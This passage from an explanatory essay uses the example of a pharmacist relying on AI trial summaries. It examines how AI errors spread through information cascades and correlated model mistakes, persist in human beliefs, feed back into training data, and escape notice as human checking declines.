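The strongest argument for disclosure is that it helps people further along the chain. A committee that knows a sentence came from an AI summary can look for the mistakes such summaries tend to make. If someone later finds a fault in the AI system, the committee can go back to the memos that relied on it. Some evidence suggests that readers respond to disclosure by checking. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared one-line and detailed notices about AI use in news articles. Both led readers to check sources more, but only the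 detailed notices lowered trust.

That result is a problem because the committee needs the detailed notices. "Written with AI assistance" could describe a corrected comma or a summary of a trial that nobody read. "AI summarised the trial, and I checked the doses but not the patient groups" would show the committee what still needs checking, but it might also reduce trust in Ana more than the vague notice would. She would bear that loss herself, while most of the benefit would go to the nurse and the patient. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge in an article for the University of Arizona that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade as AI use becomes ordinary.

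Disclosure could eventually supply the premise the committee's reasoning lacked. If Ana marks the memos that rely on AI summaries, and someone compares a sample of them with the trials, the committee will learn how well she uses the system for this task. Even a long run of good memos can't show this if she hides which ones relied on the summaries.

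## How repetition passes for independent confirmation

A committee that can't tell whether Ana's memo is right may look for a second opinion. Suppose it learns that three other hospitals also consider the drug safe for older patients. These may not be four independent judgements. The other hospitals may have followed one another's decisions, or they may all be repeating Ana's memo, which she shared with colleagues. Or their pharmacists may have worked separately but asked AI systems that make the same mistakes. Social pressure can also make people go along with a claim they doubt, but agreement can mislead even when everyone is honest and free to disagree.

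### When people follow one another

In an information cascade, people do best to copy earlier decisions regardless of their own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) set out the theory in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

In their basic model, hospitals decide one after another whether to adopt a drug, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each hospital reviews the evidence for itself, and its review is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Each can see what earlier hospitals decided but not what their reviews found.

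1. The first hospital follows its own review.
2. The second hospital can work out what the first one's review found. If its own review agrees, it makes the same decision. If not, the two reviews cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two hospitals made the same decision, the third copies them whatever its own review found. If they made different decisions, their reviews must have conflicted, so the third hospital follows its own review and the process starts again.

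If the first two hospitals adopt the drug, the third will too, whatever its own review finds. The chance that the first two both adopt is 59.5% if the drug is good (0.7 × 0.85) and 19.5% if it is bad (0.3 × 0.65), so two adoptions make it about 75% likely that the drug is good. An unfavourable review at the third hospital lowers that probability to about 57%, which still favours adopting. The fourth hospital knows that the third would have adopted either way, so it learns nothing from that decision and faces the same choice, as does every hospital after it.

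The first two hospitals start a cascade on the wrong decision 19.5% of the time. Another 21% of the time they disagree and the process starts again. The long-run chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 ÷ (1 − 0.21), or about 25%.

| Who decides | Chance of the wrong decision |
|---|---|
| One hospital using only its own review | 30% |
| A long line of hospitals that see earlier decisions | about 25% |
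| A majority of 11 independent reviews | about 8% |
| A majority of 25 independent reviews | under 2% |
| A majority of 101 independent reviews | under 0.01% |

Each hospital in the line makes the best decision it can with what it sees. But after a hundred adoptions in a row, the drug is still only about 75% likely to be good, because the last 98 add no evidence. Someone who saw only the total number of adoptions would probably be far more confident.

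In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of later work, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) point out that later hospitals would almost certainly settle on the right answer if everyone could see the reviews as well as the decisions. They also show that a respected first mover can make errors more likely. If the first hospital's review is 71% reliable and everyone knows it, the second hospital copies the first one's decision without tossing a coin, and so do all the others. The line then settles on the wrong answer 29% of the time instead of 25%.

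Cascades are also fragile. If someone publishes one unfavourable review of the same quality, the next hospital whose own review is unfavourable will reject the drug, even if a hundred hospitals have already adopted it. So an error that spread this way can be easy to correct, provided people know how little evidence supports it.

Real hospitals differ importantly from the model because they see how patients fare and don't always know who decided first. But this kind of copying does happen. The 2021 review cites a study of transplant waiting lists in which patients refused good kidneys because patients ahead of them had refused.

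In *The Invisible Ripple Effect*, Haber argues that AI errors spread by a different kind of cascade, in which professionals defer to AI text that looks authoritative before any colleague has endorsed it. That describes Ana well, but not the hospitals that know only what other hospitals decided. AI also undermines the model's most helpful assumption, that the reviews are independent. If every hospital's review were a copy of the same AI summary, publishing the reviews would not help.

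### When one source counts twice

People also overrate agreement when they hear the same evidence from several sources and count it as new each time. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003) call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias" in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*. In their model, the bias gives well-connected people more influence than their accuracy justifies.

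Suppose Ana and two other pharmacists, Ben and Carla, estimate what percentage of patients on the drug have a fall. Ben estimates 8%, while Ana and Carla each estimate 1%. Their data are equally good, so the best joint estimate is the average, 3.3%. Ben talks to Ana and Carla, who never talk to each other. After each round of conversations, everyone averages their own figure with the figures they heard.

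| | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data | 1% | 8% | 1% |
| After one round | 4.5% | 3.3% | 4.5% |
| After two rounds | 3.9% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| In the end | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Ben has the right answer after the first round but moves away from it in the second. The figures Ana and Carla give him then already include his own 8%, but he treats them as new evidence. In the final estimate, his data count one and a half times as much as Ana's or Carla's because he had more conversations. All three now agree, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

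A laboratory experiment by Corazzini, Pavesi and colleagues (2012) found that people's influence depended on both how many people they listened to and how many listened to them. This is partly sensible, since someone who has consulted widely may know more, but they may also pass on more repeated information.

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a test for whether a second expert's agreement adds evidence for a claim. The agreement is evidence only if, given that the first expert believes the claim, the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A disciple who believes whatever a guru says fails this test, and so does a hospital that follows others in a cascade.

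A second expert's endorsement can count as evidence even if she isn't fully independent of the first. Suppose Ana's memo has an 80% chance of being right, and a colleague who reads it will always endorse it if it is right. If the colleague also checks the trial report and catches half of all mistakes, her endorsement raises the chance that the memo is right to 89%. If she only reads the memo and would endorse it whether or not it was right, the chance stays at 80%, even if fifty more colleagues do the same.

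### What several opinions are worth

A formula from survey statistics gives the effective number of sources when each tends to err along with the others. If n sources are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, then

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If each source's estimate has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has variance v ÷ n. When the errors have a correlation of ρ with each other, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The average is then only as precise as one from n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources. With ten sources and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 ÷ 5.5, or about 1.8 independent sources.

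| Correlation between errors | Ten sources are worth | An unlimited number is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A thousand sources with a correlation of 0.5 provide less information than two independent ones. The formula is exact for averages, such as estimates of how often patients fall, but only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes.

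Successive human checks have the same weakness. Suppose three people check a memo and each catches half of the errors. If they miss errors independently, one error in eight gets past all three. If they share a blind spot and all miss the same errors, half get through, and the second and third checks catch nothing new.

Real checks probably fall between these extremes. If half of the errors are easy and half are hard, and each person catches 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, then each person still catches half overall. But about 36% of errors get past all three people, and nearly all of those are hard ones.

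### How often language models err alike

If several people each ask a different AI system, their agreement is weaker evidence the more often those systems make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and measured how often each pair chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had more options, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

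Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong option is more tempting than the others, and people might choose it too. Even so, the agreement is no better as confirmation. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports the most extreme cases. All 37 models in the study got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong, and on some of these they all chose the same one of nine wrong answers.

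Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. With independent votes, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

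Kohli estimated that panels of people had about twice as many effective votes. The comparison is probably biased in people's favor, though, because the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

Getting the same answer repeatedly from a single model is also weak confirmation. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each hard science or mathematics question 50 times. Answers that a model repeated more often were only slightly more likely to be right. On most of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong.

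In a smaller test, Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models. On 46 science questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 14 failures in common, and they chose the same wrong answer on 10 of those (71%). The rate expected by chance was 38%, after allowing for each model's preference for certain option letters. The excess was not statistically significant for the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, which shared only 12 failures with GPT-4.1. Some of the official answers may also be wrong, in which case a few of the shared errors were correct answers.

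Most of these models are old by late-2026 standards. Newer ones make fewer mistakes, but if the pattern Kim, Garg and colleagues found still holds, they are more likely to share the mistakes they still make.

### Why a different model may not help much

Someone who wants an independent check might ask a model from another company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied what this achieves. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

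p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, about 9.8% do, and with a correlation of 0.26, about 8.2%. Cutting each model's error rate to 15% while leaving the correlation at 0.36 helps more than lowering the correlation to 0.26, because only 6.8% then get past both.

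Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with freely available weights, reading each one's verdict from its internal activity instead of its written answer. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A committee choosing a second AI system should therefore probably care more about the system's accuracy than about which company made it.

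Correlated errors can also hurt people who never see an AI answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the rejections were mistakes. But an applicant who treated the rejections as 20 separate opinions would overestimate the evidence that they were unsuited.

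### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement between models works much better for spotting invented references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for papers on about 100 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, then searched three catalogues for the titles they gave. Only 16.5% of the titles cited by just one model matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those cited by two models and 95.6% of those cited by three or more.

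The improvement looks larger than it is because the low starting rate covers only titles that no other model cited. Of all the citations in the study, 58% matched a real work, and a recheck of 75 unmatched ones found that 8 were real too. Naser also left out the largest models and those that search the web, so the rates don't describe the best systems of late 2026. Even so, the agreement between models was clearly informative.

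The main reason is probably that there are so many ways to invent a title. Two models that both make up a reference will seldom make up the same one, while two that both remember a famous paper will name it identically. On a true-or-false question, two models that are both wrong must agree. The effect is easy to calculate for two models that are each right 70% of the time and whose failures fall on different questions no more or less often than chance would suggest:

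| Type of question | Chance of the same wrong answer when both are wrong | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | 100% | 84% |
| Four options, with the 60% rate Kim, Garg and colleagues found | 60% | 90% |
| Four options, wrong answers picked at random | 33% | 94% |
| Open-ended, wrong answers almost never match | near 0% | nearly 100% |

Agreement between sources is therefore most useful when mistaken sources are likely to give different wrong answers, and much less useful when something such as a common misconception leads them to the same one.

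Repetition by a single model was informative in Naser's study too. Only 28.6% of the references that a model gave in only one of three runs matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those it gave in at least two. But this isn't a general rule, because models also repeat invented names for software packages, the bundles of ready-made code that programmers install by name. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues reran prompts that had led models to invent package names, and the models repeated 43% of the invented names in all ten reruns. Package names are short and use predictable words, which probably explains why models repeat invented ones more readily than invented titles.

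Package names that models often invent are also dangerous, because an attacker can publish harmful code under them. A programmer who then checks whether the package exists will find it and may install it. Neither rerunning the model nor searching for the name would reveal the problem.

United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake*, an opinion article, warns that passing one AI system's output to another creates an illusion of independent validation, because the second system builds on what it receives instead of questioning it. The article offers no measurements, but a second system that sees only Ana's AI summary can't restore the missing age limit. If she gives it the trial report and asks the question afresh, it might find the limit.

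The agreement of four hospitals therefore gives the committee much better evidence for some parts of the claim than for others. If their pharmacists asked different AI systems for relevant trials and all got the same title, the trial almost certainly exists. If all four summaries say "older patients", that is much weaker evidence that the trial included 90-year-olds, because many models and many people tend to make the mistake of leaving out an age limit.

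## How AI-shaped beliefs persist, spread and return to AI models

Four pharmacists can also agree without consulting anyone, if each already holds the same belief from using an AI system. Suppose Ana read AI summaries of drug trials for a year, came to treat "older outpatients" as a single group, and then stopped using AI. If she still writes memos that way, the AI's bias has persisted. If a trainee picks up the habit from her, it has spread. If her hospital publishes its protocols and a developer trains a new model on them, the bias may return to an AI model.

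Persistence, spread and return each need separate evidence. To show persistence, researchers must take the AI away and test the same person again. To show spread, they must test people who learned from that person and never saw the AI. To show return, they must train a model on what such people wrote. Researchers have tested persistence several times but spread much less often, and the evidence on return is mostly theoretical.

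### What people keep after the AI is gone

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture showed a mixture of dark and light cells, and the correct diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. Some volunteers also saw a "positive" or "negative" label that supposedly came from an AI system. The labels were always wrong for pictures with 40% dark and 60% light cells, and right for every other mixture. These volunteers then sorted more pictures without the labels.

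Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, repeated the test with 243 new people and warned some of them that AI systems can be biased. The error rates on the misleading mixture were as follows:

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, 199 people | AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| | Never had AI | 6% | 5% |
| 2023, 197 people | AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
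| | No AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |
| 2026, 243 people | AI, then no AI | 35% | 24% |
| | AI with a warning, then no AI | 32% | 15% |
| | Never had AI | 4% | 6% |

The gap remaining after the AI was removed was about half a standard deviation in the first experiment in the table, and about 0.7 standard deviations in the 2026 experiment for people who got no warning. Practising without AI first didn't protect people, since the group that did so made as many mistakes as the others once the labels appeared. About 80% of participants in that experiment noticed that the AI made errors, so noticing wasn't enough to protect them either.

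The warning seems to have helped, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. After the AI was removed, only the unwarned group differed significantly from people who never had AI, but the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other.

Vicente and Matute considered whether people kept making errors after they stopped using the AI because they had learned its rule, or because they needed time to start paying attention again. Their results with evenly mixed pictures, which have no right answer, favour learning, because slow attention would not obviously push people's guesses in one direction. In one 2023 experiment, people who had used the AI sorted 58% of these pictures in the direction of its bias, compared with 43% for people who had not yet used it. In the other, the figures were 74% and 53%.

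The 2026 experiment took about 13 minutes in total, so "persistence" here means a few minutes. In Scientific American's *Humans Absorb Bias from AI*, Joseph Kvedar, a professor of dermatology at Harvard, points out that the 2023 study involved no medical professionals and no approved diagnostic software. Ana would know far more about drugs than the volunteers knew about an invented disease, but she would also have had a year of exposure instead of 60 pictures.

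A different research group found a similar effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. People first answered alone, then saw the answer of an AI that labelled about 65% of the groups "more sad", and could change their answer. Before using the AI, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While using it, they gave that answer 56.3% of the time even before seeing the AI's answer for that group, a change of 0.84 standard deviations. By the last block of trials, the rate had reached 61.4%.

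Accurate advice also carried over into people's own judgments. In another task, people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their own average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, while a biased one shifted their estimates in the direction of its bias. The two algorithms influenced people about equally, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long any of these changes last.

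If a bias learned from AI lasts for months, disclosing AI use won't always reveal AI's influence. Ana could write a memo without AI, truthfully say so, and still pass on that bias to the committee, which would have no reason to look for it.

### When a belief has been offloaded

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, propose a name for beliefs that people get from AI and then keep. Ordinary cognitive offloading means using the outside world to save mental effort, such as storing a password on a computer. Belief offloading means letting an AI system do the work of forming or maintaining a belief. They give three conditions, which apply to Ana like this:

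1. **Uptake.** Ana believes that the drug is safe for older outpatients at least partly because the AI's summary presented it that way.
2. **Formation.** She acts on the belief by writing the memo, and reasons from it when colleagues ask questions.
3. **Integration.** Months later, she still holds the belief and uses it in other decisions.

The third condition separates a lasting belief from a single act of reliance. Guingrich and colleagues aren't entirely consistent about requiring it. Their formal definition includes all three conditions, but they later say that a case meeting only the first two may already count. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

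On a strict reading, the nurse can't meet the conditions because she has never used the AI. Guingrich and colleagues define belief offloading as an event in which a person interacts with the system, and they contrast it with testimony, in which one person passes a belief to another, as happened with the nurse. She has still offloaded her belief, but onto the committee, and most of what makes the conditions worrying applies to her as well. Her belief exists because of the AI's wording, she acts on it, and she may hold it for years.

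The nurse seems to have inherited an offloaded belief. That difference affects how the belief can be corrected. Ana could ask a newer model the same question and get a better answer, which might change her mind. The nurse has no AI conversation to return to, so a correction has to reach her through people. Guingrich and colleagues expect this kind of spread, and argue that a minority of heavy users could shift beliefs across a network in which most people never offload any. They leave open whether beliefs that started with AI spread differently from beliefs that started with people.

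### Learning from people who learned from a machine

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of spread, and it concerns a useful discovery. In the study, 1,155 people worked on puzzles in which they moved through a network and collected points. The best strategy was to accept three small losses early to reach much larger gains. People dislike losses, and in the populations without machines only one participant in 600 found this strategy. A small learning program found it after about five minutes of practice on 1,000 networks.

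Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, the program took three of the eight places in the first generation and none in later ones. Each player after the first generation saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one, and watched and copied that player's moves. Players knew that some of the earlier players might be machines, but not which ones.

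In the second generation, 90% of players chose a machine to learn from, which made them first-order users. The third generation could learn only from people, so it experienced second-order effects, and the fourth and fifth experienced third-order ones. In nine of the 15 populations, some players in every generation used the machine's strategy. In the other six, people learned it and then lost it. In the second generation, populations that began with machines scored about 405 points more per puzzle than all-human ones. In the fifth, they scored about 229 more. The benefit probably shrank as it was passed on, but the margins of error overlap.

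Many of the players understood the strategy of accepting losses. Between about 30% and 50% in each generation described it in their own words, although the next generation never saw these descriptions. The strategy could also survive when most of the eight players in a generation failed to learn it, because the next generation could copy a player who had learned it.

The main reason not to apply this result to Ana's memo is that players could see each other's scores. This let 87% of them learn from the best performer available, which kept a good strategy in use and would have eliminated a bad one. In simulations where agents could not easily tell who was doing well, the good strategy did not last. A nurse reading a protocol sees no score, so harmful advice can spread as easily as good advice. Brinkmann and colleagues did not test whether people would pass on a harmful machine strategy.

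In another condition, Glickman and Sharot told 50 people that the biased AI's answers came from another participant. This resembles Ana relaying AI answers under her own name. These people still became more biased, by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for those who knew the answers came from an AI. A real colleague would probably weaken the effect further by disagreeing with the AI some of the time.

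Contributions from people can also survive later work by AI. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided story writing into six stages, from a plan to a second revision. When one person wrote the plan and AI agents did the rest, the stories were more varied than those from all-AI chains and just as creative. The AI agents tended to keep and elaborate what was already in a draft, while people more often removed or transformed it. Stories have no right answers, so the result may not apply to factual documents. If it does, an error in a first draft is more likely to survive editing by an AI system than editing by a person.

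Researchers can also look for spread in changes to language. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI help made different writers' vocabulary and style more alike. That is a first-order effect, because the writers had the AI's suggestions in front of them. If words that AI systems favour became more common in unscripted speech, that would be better evidence of persistence. It would still be weak evidence about beliefs, since a lecturer can pick up a word from a colleague without adopting the colleague's opinions.

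### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

If AI-shaped beliefs were spreading widely, people's mistakes should have come to resemble AI mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for this resemblance on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 already settled questions, and compared the models' errors with those of the site's users.

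The three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the effective-number formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The correlation probably overstates how alike the models are, because any two forecasters' errors depend partly on whether the same event happens. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular false belief.

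Spiro then compared the pattern of bias across five topics. Bias here is the average forecast minus the share of events that happened, in percentage points:

| Topic | Models | People before ChatGPT | People after ChatGPT | Questions after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 | 11 |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 | 19 |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 | 6 |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 | 15 |
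| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 | 8 |

The correlation between the models' pattern and the human pattern was 0.87 before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 afterwards. It should have risen if people had been absorbing the models' biases. Spiro concludes that the models learned biases people already had, and suggests that AI may do more harm by confirming old errors than by introducing new ones.

The first part of that conclusion is plausible, since the models learned from human writing. The fall from 0.87 to −0.28 is much less certain. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have noticed the models' biases and corrected for them, the mix of questions may have changed, or the fall may have been chance. Chance is a strong candidate, because a statistical test gave no sign of a real change (p = 0.92). The reversal also depends on one row of the table, technology, which had only eight questions after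 ChatGPT. Without that row, the correlations are about 0.55 before ChatGPT and 0.41 after.

A separate test used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the truth. After Spiro adjusted for the movement towards the truth, the shift towards the models' answers was not significant. However, the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The crowd's second forecasts also dated from as early as February 2023, before anyone could have consulted the newer models in the comparison.

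Metaculus users are also unusually hard to mislead. Their combined forecasts were much more accurate than those of any of the three models, and they eventually learn whether they were right. Spiro's results are some evidence against AI biases spreading rapidly among skilled forecasters, but they provide little evidence about people who rarely learn how their decisions turned out.

### How a bias could return to the models

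Matute told Scientific American that she feared "a loop, which will be very difficult to get out of", in which biased AI makes people more biased and they produce more biased AI. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that this is already happening. They cite hiring experiments in which people copied the racial preferences of a moderately biased AI almost exactly, and resisted only when its bias was extreme. They say the resulting decisions end up in the data used to train the next model.

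Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue for that last step but do not demonstrate it. They also cite studies in which some biases were stronger in newer models, but this might be because better models are better at picking up biases in old text. Glickman and Sharot came nearest to testing the loop. They trained an AI on the answers of 50 people with a slight bias, who called 53% of the groups of faces "more sad". The AI raised this to 65%, and a new set of people then learned from the AI. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second AI on the new people's answers, which would have closed the loop.

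Glickman and Sharot's experiment shows how an AI can enlarge a small bias. If the answers in the training data are random except that 53% of them are "more sad", a system trained to be right as often as possible should answer "more sad" every time. Their AI did this when they trained it on labels like these. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same bias, the bias stayed at 3 percentage points. Noisy human judgements are therefore riskier to learn from than careful ones. A language model that varied its answers in the same proportions as its training text would enlarge the bias less.

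For Ana's mistake to return in this way, someone has to publish it, a developer has to collect it, and it has to appear often enough to outweigh correct versions. Most hospital memos are never published, but the invented references that Zhao and colleagues counted in scientific papers already have been. Filters that remove machine-written text would not solve the problem, because a protocol that a committee writes itself is human writing, even if the claim in it came from an AI.

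#### Replacing human text or adding to it

Model collapse is the gradual loss of variety, especially of rare content, when each new model trains on the output of earlier ones. Researchers disagree about how serious it is, largely because they make different assumptions about whether the existing human writing stays in the training data. Losses build up quickly if AI output replaces that writing, but are much smaller if developers add AI output to it.

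Suppose 100 published protocols mention a drug, and some of them include an age limit. In each round, a new model learns from all the available protocols and writes 100 more. By chance, the limit will appear slightly more or less often in the new batch than in the protocols the model learned from. If each new batch replaces the old one, these differences accumulate until either all the protocols include the limit or none do. If people keep the old protocols, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so it changes the overall proportion less.

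Suppose the models also have a consistent bias and omit the limit in one in ten cases where they should include it. The table gives the average results. "Variety" is the chance that two randomly chosen protocols differ about the limit.

| | Old text | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety left, with chance variation only | Replaced | 90% | 37% |
| | Kept | over 99% | over 99% |
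| Protocols with the limit, as a share of the original rate, with a consistent bias | Replaced | 35% | under 0.01% |
| | Kept | 81% | 66% |

Keeping the old text almost eliminates losses from chance, but it only slows losses from a consistent bias. It also helps less if the amount of AI text grows quickly. If each round doubled the total, after ten rounds the age limit would fall to about 60% of its original rate instead of 81%.

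The worst forecasts of model collapse look too pessimistic, because people are likely to keep most existing text. It is more plausible that claims will slowly lose their caveats as they pass from one model to the next through people and published documents. Ghafouri and Ferrara found a similar drift in chains of AI agents. Developers can counter it by checking important claims or giving more weight to reliable sources.

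#### How a false belief could lock in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) focuses more on how confident people are in their beliefs than on how varied those beliefs are. It describes a feedback loop in which models learn what people believe, repeat it to them, and then learn again from people who have become surer of it. This loop could lead a whole society to settle on a false belief and stop responding to evidence against it.

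The arithmetic is similar to Ben's mistake of counting his own data twice. Suppose 100 doctors have each observed one patient on the drug, and a model pools what they write. If each doctor treats the model's answer as 100 new observations, each becomes as confident as someone who has seen 101 patients. A later model that took their confidence at face value would count 10,100 observations instead of 100. If the doctors then observed 100 new patients, those patients should make up half of the evidence, but they would make up only about 1% of the model's count.

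Real people and models accept claims less readily than this. Doctors discount what a chatbot tells them, and developers don't simply add up how sure everyone sounds. The loop is also weakest where people can see that a belief is wrong, as the players in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment could. A protocol that made most patients ill within a day would soon be dropped, however many models repeated it. One that slightly raised the risk of falls in 90-year-olds could stay in use for years, because any one nurse would see only a few falls and could attribute each one to age.

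## Why people stop checking

Someone who rarely sees an AI system fail has little reason to check its answers, just as a nurse who sees only a few falls has little reason to question the protocol. People become warier when they see more errors. In the experiment that compared errors on easy and hard tasks, Anthis and colleagues showed 577 American adults how an AI tool handled ten requests to draw a diagram. The tool got one, three or five wrong, depending on the group. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, for a 50-cent reward if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

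That is a fairly weak reaction. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the rate they had seen, and cared only about the average payoff, would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents. Part of the gap may come from the design, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted they could. The experiment also gave participants no way to check a diagram before relying on it, so it measured only whether they used the tool.

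People further along a chain get even less of this correction. Suppose Ana's AI system gets 20% of its trial summaries wrong, and she properly checks one in ten. In 100 summaries, she finds only about two of the 20 errors. She corrects those before writing her memos, so the committee never learns of them. The other 18 or so reach the committee looking like everything else she sends.

A more reliable AI system can make this worse. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, an opinion essay, Stein argues that people check less as a system improves, and so miss a larger share of its remaining mistakes. The essay offers no new data, but if checking drops enough, more errors can get through overall. Suppose Ana's system errs in 10% of summaries, and she checks them all and catches three-quarters of the mistakes. Then 2.5% of her memos are wrong. If she moves to a system that errs in 4% and checks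 only a quarter of its summaries, just as carefully, about 3.3% are wrong. A system that erred in less than 2.5% would leave the committee better off even if she stopped checking.

Ana also has a weak incentive to check, because it takes her half an hour and most of the harm from a missed mistake falls on patients she will never meet.

### When colleagues stop checking

People also take cues from each other. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Ahana Biswas (2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly face a task and choose whether to solve it alone, accept an AI answer or verify one. They mostly choose whichever option seems best, given how good they believe the AI is. They learn whether an answer was right if they verify it, but get only a weaker and overly optimistic impression if they accept it unchecked.

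In Biswas's simulation, a person's overreliance score is 1 if they accept a wrong answer unchecked, 0.5 if they accept a partly right answer unchecked, and 0 otherwise. Before the simulated people had any contact with each other, their average score ranged from 0.03 with a good AI system on easy tasks to 0.28 with a poor one on hard tasks.

Biswas then let people who were doing hard tasks with the poor system learn from their neighbours' results. Overreliance stayed at 0.30–0.31, whether the connections were random or ran through a few very well-connected people. The neighbours were using the same AI system on the same kinds of task, so sharing results made people's trust more similar without changing the average.

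Overreliance rose to about 0.51 when people could see their neighbours accepting answers unchecked and were more drawn to doing the same as more neighbours did it. The share of people verifying answers fell from 29% to 0.4%. The habit they copied gave no evidence about whether the answers were right, unlike the decisions people copy in an information cascade.

Well-connected people affected overreliance only under certain conditions. When everyone shared results, starting the best-connected people with too much trust in the AI barely changed overreliance (0.313 instead of 0.303), because experience soon corrected that trust. When people shared opinions instead, cautious well-connected people lowered overreliance from 0.299 to 0.272. Trusting ones raised average trust but changed behaviour little, since most people already relied on the AI too much. A senior pharmacist who tells colleagues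 that the AI system is "fine" might therefore do more harm than one who shows them her results.

Biswas also tested three ways to restore checking, starting from a population in which unchecked use had become normal. "Loss" is how much worse people did than if they had always made the best choice:

| Change | Share who verify | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 0.22 |
| People can see others verifying, and this attracts them | 100% | 0.07 |
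| Seeing unchecked use attracts people 40% less | 17% | 0.20 |
| Verifying costs 75% less | 12% | 0.24 |

Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checks easier. The table only weakly supports that ranking because the changes weren't equally strong. Biswas made seeing others verify more than three times as influential as seeing unchecked use, and weaker settings restored checking only partly. A separate analysis found that, with a poor AI system and hard tasks, the effort needed to verify affected overreliance more than any other setting.

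Checking may also be hard to make visible, because a checked memo looks the same as an unchecked one. Ana's colleagues are most likely to notice how quickly she finishes.

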